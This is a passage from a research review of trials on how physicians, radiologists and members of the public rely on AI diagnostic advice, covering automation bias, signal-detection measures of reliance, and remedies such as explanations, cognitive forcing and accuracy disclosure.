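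Three physicians who did not know the group assignments graded the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given unmodified advice scored 84.9%, and the group given advice containing errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% of cases with erroneous advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

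These averages include the three cases on which both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was twice as large, or about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model. If the errors had no effect on the other participants, the loss on those cases was roughly 40 points among those who consulted it. Both estimates are too high if physicians who noticed an error also began to doubt the good advice, because part of the loss would then have come from the three cases without errors.

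The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

There is a similar problem in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong AI interpretations of breast images. The study counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even though some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI.

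Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often doctors make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and a diagnostic assistant ran in the background even when the doctors could not see its suggestions. The researchers did not plant its errors. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, so about 70% of the apparent deference would have occurred without the advice. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the study has ties to the company that makes the assistant. Still, running the AI silently for a control group is an easy way to find out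 how many of its mistakes doctors would have made anyway.

### What right advice gains and wrong advice costs

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it when clinicians saw no heatmaps, and by about twice as much when they did. This does not show that wrong advice is more persuasive than right advice, because clinicians who are right 73% of the time give 73 right answers in every 100 that wrong advice could change and 27 wrong answers that right advice could correct. If they changed their answers equally often in both cases, wrong advice would lower their accuracy 2.7 times as much as right advice raised it.

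For someone who responds in this way, advice breaks even when the AI's error rate equals their own. If u is the person's unaided accuracy, e the AI's error rate and f the chance that the person gives way in a disagreement, then on a yes-or-no question

net effect = (1 − e)(1 − u)f − euf = (1 − u − e)f

assuming that the AI is equally likely to err on cases the person finds easy and hard. The effect is positive only if e is below 1 − u. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time would therefore help a clinician who is right 73% of the time and harm one who is right 90% of the time, unless the better clinician is also better at spotting its errors.

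As in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, the net effect depends on the error rate the researchers choose. If a share b of cases come with a biased model's predictions and the rest with the standard model's, accuracy changes by 2.9(1 − b) − 11.3b points without heatmaps and by 4.4(1 − b) − 9.1b points with them.

| Share of cases with a biased model | Net effect without heatmap | Net effect with heatmap |
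|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5 points | +3.1 points |
| 50% | −4.2 points | −2.4 points |

The measured effect of AI advice on diagnosis depends on the share of cases in which the model is biased. The net effect changes from helpful to harmful when that share reaches about 20% without heatmaps, or about 33% with them. Two trials with different shares of biased cases could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI improves diagnosis, even if clinicians responded to each case in exactly the same way.

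The main result from Qazi and colleagues also depends on their error rate. Errors in half the cases lowered scores by 14 points compared with good advice. If the score on each affected case falls by 28 points, errors in one case out of ten would lower the average by 2.8 points. Physicians could still be better off than without AI, but the trial did not measure how much good advice helped them.

These calculations, like the one for Shaw and Nave's chatbot, assume that people follow advice equally readily at any error rate. If clinicians trusted the AI more when errors were rare, each correct recommendation would help more and each wrong one would do more harm.

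### Whether experience protects

In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, more than twice the inexperienced radiologists' share. There were only five very experienced radiologists, but the 95% confidence interval for their result, about 34% to 57%, is above the inexperienced group's interval of about 10% to 29%. The moderately experienced group did little better than the inexperienced one. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

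Experienced radiologists might have found those mammograms easier, so this may not be resistance to advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides a better comparison, because its nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as normal.

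| Experience | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The groups performed almost equally well without AI, so the differences came from how they responded to its marks. But there were only nine readers, so each group's 30 ratings probably came from three people, and one unusually sceptical or trusting reader could change a group's result considerably.

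Experience may protect less when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The researchers had included more AI errors than usual. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their professional practice did not prevent this drop. Readers have no mark to inspect when the AI misses something, whereas they can examine and reject a false mark. The study did not compare readers by experience, so it cannot show whether the most experienced ones did better.

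Job titles are a poor measure of experience. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The radiographers included newly qualified people, who may be no more accurate than final-year students.

### Whether training in AI protects

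All 44 physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the AI course, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost just as many points, or more.

To find out whether errors lower trained physicians' scores less than untrained physicians' scores, researchers would need to randomize both the training and the errors. This requires many more participants, because they have to estimate a difference between two differences. Suppose errors lower untrained physicians' scores by 14 points and training halves the loss to 7. If scores vary as much as they did in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, a study would need about 240 physicians, 60 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of training.

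The training might also need to cover more than AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If doctors are vulnerable to confident advice in general, a course on the weaknesses of language models would address only part of the problem.

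### What the cases leave out

No patient is harmed if a participant gets a written case wrong, so these experiments cannot show whether doctors would check advice more carefully if a patient's health depended on it. When Haduong and Smith made lay participants in another task pay for wrong answers, the participants became slightly worse at keeping a right answer when given wrong advice. But doctors may respond differently to a risk to a patient than crowd workers do to losing 80 cents.

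The time available also varies widely. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a Japanese trial from 2021, participants had two minutes to read each case and write down up to three diagnoses. The list of ten suggestions lacked the right diagnosis in half of the 16 cases, and checking it in that time would be difficult. Someone who follows wrong advice after two minutes may be short of time rather than biased.

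Doctors in a clinic can also gather more information. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* explains that the Japanese cases contained only the patient's history and vital signs, so participants could not examine the patient or order a test that might have contradicted the AI. The radiographers and students viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and could not return to an earlier image until the end of each examination. In practice, a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may discover the mistake when a blood test comes back. A score based on a single answer does not distinguish such a mistake from one that is never found.

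Other omissions could make the experiments look too reassuring. A written case presents one patient whose relevant details have already been selected, and participants only have to diagnose. A doctor on a ward has to pick out those details while dealing with interruptions and other patients. The AI also errs much more often in experiments than a good tool would, which gives participants more reason to stay alert. A radiologist in routine practice might see hundreds of right suggestions before a wrong one. In this respect, the ten right suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment are closer to clinical practice than the 12 errors that followed.

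## Clinical trials in which people with AI scored below the AI

In several trials, doctors with access to a language model scored well below the model. If a model scores 92% on a set of cases, a doctor who copies its answers should score about 92% too. The doctors may never have obtained the model's best answer, or they may have misunderstood it, rejected it, or followed the model on cases it got wrong. All four lower the final score, so researchers need other data to tell them apart.

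### Fifty physicians with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the physicians could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly assigned half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

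For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know the group assignments awarded up to 3 points for the possible diagnoses, 12 for the findings, and 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps. A physician who got all the diagnoses and next steps right but wrote down no findings would score 7 out of 19.

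The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Physicians with GPT-4 were at most slightly faster, and that difference could also be due to chance.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 alone. They refined a prompt, entered it with the full text and questions of each case, and ran it three times per case. These answers had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, but with only 18 answers from the model, the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points. Some of this lead may also reflect the rubric, because a language model fills in every box at length, which a physician with ten minutes per case may not do.

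The physicians had to write their own prompts, with no training in how to use the chatbot, and never saw the answers that scored 92%. A physician who pasted in the whole case might have received a similar answer, but asking only about the causes of a single symptom would not have produced one. The trial is therefore a good test of what happens when a hospital gives its staff a chatbot, but it doesn't reliably measure how physicians respond to an excellent answer.

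Goh and colleagues saved the physicians' chats, and all 22 physicians whose chats were still available had used GPT-4. The benefit was therefore not small because everyone ignored the model, though some may have used it on only a few cases. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions are all plausible explanations.

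### Later trials that found gains

Much the same research group ran a second trial with GPT-4 at about the same time, and this time found a benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 92 physicians what to do for patients in five written cases. Such questions often have several reasonable answers. For example, if a scan happens to show a lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may suit one with a short life expectancy. Panels of five experts wrote the scoring rubric for each case.

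Physicians scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as physicians using it, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from a 9-point lead for GPT-4 alone to a 7-point lead for the physicians.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the two trials may have had different results because of the task, the information available, the scoring or how physicians used the model. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two estimated benefits are 4.5 points apart, well within what sampling error could produce. The rubric may also have favoured physicians with GPT-4, because it rewarded long answers by giving points for every reasonable item and deducting none for wrong ones. Physicians with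 GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Everett and colleagues reused the first trial's cases and scoring scheme, which makes the two trials easier to compare. Their customized GPT-4 compared its assessment with the physician's, pointed out where the two differed and criticized both. A member of the research team showed participants how to paste the entire case into the system. Physicians scored 7 to 10 points higher with it than without AI, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

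This suggests that giving the model the whole case matters, but participants were not randomized between the two trials. Everett and colleagues' participants took part a year later, and 39% of them used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial. Different people also graded the answers. However, the later trial's AI-alone score has the advantage of measuring the quality of advice that physicians actually saw, because it comes from a sample of the opinions the system gave to the AI-first group.

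In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult kidney cases with or without GPT-5. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could revise their answers. They could not converse with GPT-5. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

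| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 account | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 account | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 suggestion | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the kidney trial, AI raised participants' scores substantially, but they still scored far below the AI alone. The control group had no other resources to consult, which probably made the benefit larger than it would have been in the first GPT-4 trial. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians who had also taken an AI course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it.

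Cusacovich and colleagues tested a real-time diagnostic assistant that listened as family doctors questioned simulated patients. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% when they could not, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The control group in this trial also could not look anything up.

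The researchers could not detect a difference between doctors using the assistant and the assistant alone. In this study, however, even the assistant's own score depended on the doctor's questions, because it had only the information that came up in the conversation. If a doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, both could miss the diagnosis.

The benefit seemed concentrated in the harder half of the cases. Accuracy rose by about 44 points in the most difficult quarter and 31 points in the next, but fell by about 8 points in the easiest. Part of this pattern is probably an artifact of how the researchers measured difficulty. They defined a difficult case as one that doctors without AI had got wrong, so if those few doctors were unlucky on a case, it would look difficult and AI would appear to improve accuracy on it greatly.

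### Members of the public

Patients usually know less than doctors about which symptoms to mention and how to judge an AI's reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home.

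When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either question.

In the conversations, users often left out details that a model needed, so the models mentioned a relevant condition less often than when given the full description. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but many users left it out of their final answers. The models usually suggested more than one condition, and users had to work out which to take seriously.

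### Radiologists given probabilities

A chatbot's advice depends on what the user types, which makes it hard to study how people use the advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing 227 radiologists a fixed AI estimate, for each chest X-ray, of the probability that the patient had a given condition. The radiologists then reported their own probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

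Every radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI had not used the history, so the history could give radiologists information that its predictions did not reflect. Most participants saw each patient once. Another 33 read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings, and 35 read X-rays of 50 patients first without AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers compare what a radiologist believed about the same patient with and without the AI's prediction.

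No definitive test exists for most of the conditions, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The best combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's unaided judgment would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the correct answer by 4%.

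### Why useful information made some judgments worse

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own opinion. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before advice)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the AI's prediction if the condition is present divided by its probability if the condition is absent. An ideal reasoner sets b, the weight on this evidence, and d, the weight on their own opinion, to 1, and works out the ratio given what they have already seen in the X-ray. In the best-fitting version of the model, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also acted as if the AI's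 prediction were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI reports 40%. If the radiologist forgets that the AI has seen the same shadow, they will compare its 40% with the usual 10%. Going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by 6, from 1/9 to 2/3, so the AI's prediction looks like further evidence for the condition. If the radiologist gave that evidence full weight, their probability would rise from 50% to 86%. With the estimated weights, it would rise to about 61%.

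But if the AI usually reports 60% when such a shadow is a sign of disease, its 40% is a reason to lower the estimate. The radiologist was therefore wrong to raise it, and giving the AI more weight would have made the mistake worse.

Underweighting alone could not have caused this harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gets closer to the right probability. The model therefore reproduces the results only if it includes the second mistake, correlation neglect. It then correctly predicts that radiologists will raise their probabilities after many uncertain AI predictions when an ideal reasoner would lower them. This is real-world evidence for the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues studied in theory.

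The estimates depend on the assumption that radiologists' reported probabilities capture everything that they and the AI both took from the image. The researchers cannot fully test this assumption, and they did not preregister this part of the analysis. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) provides some independent support for the underweighting, which it also found in a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations.

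Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. The effect of AI also varied around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with it.

### Four explanations for the gap

Researchers need a record of the AI's responses to determine whether people obtained good advice. To determine whether people rejected good advice or wrongly accepted bad advice, researchers also need to know what those people would have answered without advice. Researchers recorded more of this information in some trials than in others.

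| Trial | Advice not obtained | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 account | Saved chats could show it | No first answers | No first answers |
| Management, GPT-4 account | Scores alone cannot show it | No first answers | No first answers |
| Diagnosis, customized GPT-4 | Saved chats show it | First and final answers, AI-second group only | First and final answers, AI-second group only |
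| Members of the public | Saved chats show it | Chats and final answers give a partial picture | Chats and final answers give a partial picture |
| Chest X-rays | Everyone in the AI conditions saw the prediction | Repeated readings by the same radiologist | Repeated readings by the same radiologist |
| Real-time assistant | The assistant displayed its suggestions | Comparison with hidden suggestions | Comparison with hidden suggestions |
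| Kidney cases, GPT-5 suggestion | Everyone in the AI group saw the suggestion | First and final answers | First and final answers |

One possible explanation for the lower scores is that people did not obtain the advice the AI could have given. This best fits the results for the public, because the models did much better with the full descriptions than in conversation. It probably also explains some of the gap in the first GPT-4 trial, where physicians scored 16 points below the model. Physicians who pasted whole cases into the customized version scored only 2 to 8 points below it. Researchers could test this explanation properly by using the same model for everyone and randomly assigning some physicians an empty chat window and others the model's finished answer.

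When physicians in the AI-second group pasted in their own answers along with the case, the customized model often repeated those answers, so the physicians may have missed the different opinion it would otherwise have given.

The kidney trial has the clearest evidence of doctors rejecting right advice. On 178 occasions, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected their answer on 85 of these, a RAIR of 48%, and left it wrong on the other 93. Only one initially right answer became wrong after a wrong suggestion, so over-reliance cannot explain why doctors scored 20 points below GPT-5.

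Bentegeac and colleagues report one harmful switch out of 69 initially right answers. That count matches the share of all first answers in the AI group that were right (25.4%), so it appears to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with. If so, the figure cannot be converted into an RSR, and it may make doctors look more resistant to wrong advice than they were.

The AI group's initial 25.4% was well below the control group's 37.2%. The AI group was somewhat less experienced, but its members may also have put less effort into a first answer knowing that help was coming. The AI group's improvement from 25.4% to 57.5% therefore probably overstates the benefit of the advice, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the better estimate.

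Physicians in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group also gained far more from the advice than they lost. On the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, 52 cases improved by a total of 102 points and 12 got worse by a total of 13. These changes measure the net effect of the consultation, but not how often physicians turned down a good suggestion, which would require a separate grade for each piece of advice.

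Doctors in the trial of the real-time assistant may have accepted some of its wrong advice. Before adjustment, seeing a wrong suggestion made doctors about 16 percentage points more likely to rank that diagnosis first, although this difference could be due to chance. Seeing a right suggestion raised agreement by 18 points, from 64% to 82%, which suggests that doctors could barely tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They still benefited overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

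People can reject too much advice and accept the wrong advice at the same time. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, but they also moved towards its uncertain predictions when they should have moved away. Telling them to trust the AI more would help on some X-rays and hurt on others.

None of these trials directly measured whether participants understood the AI's advice. A kidney specialist who kept a wrong diagnosis may have considered GPT-5's suggestion and disagreed, or may have skimmed it and misunderstood it. The radiologists treated the AI as independent evidence, perhaps because they misunderstood what information it had already used, or because they understood both probabilities but combined them incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Researchers could separate them by asking participants, just before the final answer, to write down what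 the AI recommended, how confident it was and what information it had used. Errors in these descriptions would show misunderstanding, and participants who made none but still kept a different answer would have rejected the advice.

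## Testing whether explanations and other remedies improve reliance

Designers have tried to improve reliance by explaining the AI's advice, making people think before they see it, showing how often the AI is right, or showing the separate assessments behind a recommendation. When the AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will tend to raise their scores, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

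In the 100-case example, the person accepts 60% of right advice when their first answer was wrong, and 40% of wrong advice when their first answer was right. Suppose a remedy raises these rates to 80% and 63%. The person now corrects 24 mistakes instead of 18, but when wrong advice conflicts with a right first answer, they keep 3.7 right answers on average instead of 6. Accuracy rises from 74% to about 78%. If the researcher reports only accuracy, the person's judgment appears to have improved.

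### Separating discrimination from willingness

Researchers can use signal detection theory to check whether a remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong or only changes how readily they accept advice. The theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing and people accept it when it passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between how convincing right and wrong advice seem on average, in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same measure for people working with automated classifiers. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is halfway between the two averages, negative when people accept advice readily, and positive when they resist it.

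*Beyond AI advice* calculates both from the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.842.

| | Before the remedy | After it |
|---|---|---|
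| Right advice accepted | 60% (z = 0.253) | 80% (z = 0.842) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% (z = −0.253) | 63% (z = 0.332) |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| c | 0 | −0.59 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 78% |

The remedy made the person more willing to follow advice but did not change their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′. With a d′ of 0.51, greater willingness alone can raise accuracy only to 80%, the same as the AI alone. Reaching that accuracy requires accepting about 99% of right advice and 97% of wrong advice. The rational decision-maker who followed the AI only on clear images accepted 26 of 30 right recommendations and 2 of 10 wrong ones, which gave a d′ of 1.95 and an accuracy of 84%.

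One person's 40 disagreements give a very imprecise estimate of d′. Even if the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.4 to 1.4, so researchers have to pool data from many people.

Without first answers, researchers can only calculate d′ from all the cases, so the result includes people's own skill at the task. On a yes-or-no question, someone who ignores the AI and is right 80% of the time will match 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. Researchers can use these values to compare groups that judged the same cases, but can't compare them with values calculated from disagreements.

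People's reliance on AI advice starts out poor. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, which cover medical diagnosis, misinformation and several other tasks, people who disagreed with the advice accepted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63, meaning that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also reluctant to change their minds.

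### Explanations

Researchers hoped that people would notice when an AI's explanation made no sense. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the workers, because earlier experiments had used much stronger AIs, so participants could do well by agreeing blindly. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words or a short written argument.

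On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, as greater willingness would. (On the book reviews, explanations helped people reject wrong advice, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people.)

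Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for two answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain advice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI improves accuracy only when people can find the right answer without it.

Later comparisons have mostly been as discouraging. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people explanations based on important features, similar examples or both, and found no improvement on any measure of reliance. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* examined 16 groups that received explanations in experiments from 2019 to 2024 and found no consistent change in d′ or c.

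Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that these failures occur because people have little reason to check an explanation when checking takes as much effort as doing the task. Their five studies with 731 people used mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that picked an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Its explanation highlighted a route through the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

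The highlighted route did not clearly change over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Written directions for the same route did not help, presumably because following them was tedious. In a version where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

The highlighted route probably helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, rather than just making them more sceptical. Scepticism alone could also have reduced over-reliance, but accuracy on the largest mazes rose, and rejecting advice indiscriminately would normally lower accuracy when the AI is right four times out of five. The route could help in this way because it amounted to a proof, since any route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right. Highlighting words in a hotel review cannot prove that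 the review is genuine.

Explanations can also draw people away from better ways of checking. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, participants in every condition opened the evidence behind the AI's verdict to check claims. They used the evidence less when the AI also gave a prose explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient.

### Three ways for a language model to explain a diagnosis

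Language models can write out an argument for each case, so the older results may not apply to them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI advice. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

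| Output | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how the rates varied with whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

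Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors. Their results support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. When the list's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists usually followed it, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those seven cases. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those given the bare diagnosis. Calculated from all cases, d′ is roughly 2.0 with step-by-step reasoning and 1.8 with the bare diagnosis, a difference that chance could easily produce. With the list it is at most about 0.8.

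Part of the benefit came from better advice, since asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the model right more often. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the correctness of the diagnosis and the explanation. But when they kept only cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. They note that this also removes the cases where the format could matter most. An experiment could settle whether the format itself helps by giving every group the same diagnoses and varying only the explanation.

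### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people engage with a case before they can accept the advice, for example by making them wait for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with two ordinary ways of showing explanations, in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

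Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people reject more right advice. In the 100-case example, if forcing lowers acceptance of right advice from 60% to 45% and of wrong advice from 40% to 26%, the over-reliance rate improves from 70% to 63%. But d′ is still about 0.5, and accuracy falls from 74% to 71%.

Asking for an answer before showing the advice is another way to make people think first. Answering first made the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues slightly less willing to follow the AI (c rose from −0.72 to −0.57) and no more discerning (d′ was 1.97, compared with 2.06 when the AI's output came immediately). These values are calculated from agreement rates on the findings with the most dependable answers. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing a language model's opinion also did no better than those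 who saw it first.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of disclosing an AI's accuracy. They used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. The 545 participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, saw GPT-4's guesses, and could switch to them. Participants earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was right. The researchers selected transcripts to set GPT-4's accuracy at 20%, 40% or 60%, and told half the participants the figure.

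The table shows how often people switched, as a share of all transcripts, and how much their accuracy changed. The last column gives the change that random switching at the same rates would produce, assuming people are as accurate on transcripts the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right, and split their mistakes evenly between the two impostors. It equals the share of disagreements in which people switched, multiplied by (the AI's accuracy minus their own).

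| AI's accuracy | Switched, hidden / disclosed | Change in points, hidden / disclosed | Random switching, hidden / disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 14% | −5 / +0.4 | −3.7 / −1.0 |
| 40% | 24% / 17% | −2 / +2 | 0 / −0.5 |
| 60% | 25% / 23% | +10 / +10 | +8.5 / +8.4 |

Switching to the AI's guesses at random would have produced results within three points of all those observed, so there is little sign that people could tell which guesses were right, with or without disclosure. Disclosure changed how willing they were to follow the AI. Participants who were not told the AI's accuracy expected about 60% whichever AI they had, so disclosing it made a difference only when it was lower than that. Following a bad AI less is an improvement even if people get no better at telling its right guesses from its wrong ones, and it prevented the five-point loss with the weakest AI.

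Disclosing accuracy did not make people rely enough on the best AI. Anyone who always took its guess would have scored 60%, but participants scored only 46% to 48%. They thought their own guesses were right about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was about 37%. People also need a realistic idea of their own accuracy to use an AI's accuracy figure well.

Researchers should be careful about when they measure these expectations. In additional sessions, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants to predict the AI's accuracy before seeing its guesses, and this changed how often participants switched to the weakest AI's guesses.

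A confidence rating for each case can show which recommendations are wrong, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds in a mathematical analysis that people may do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

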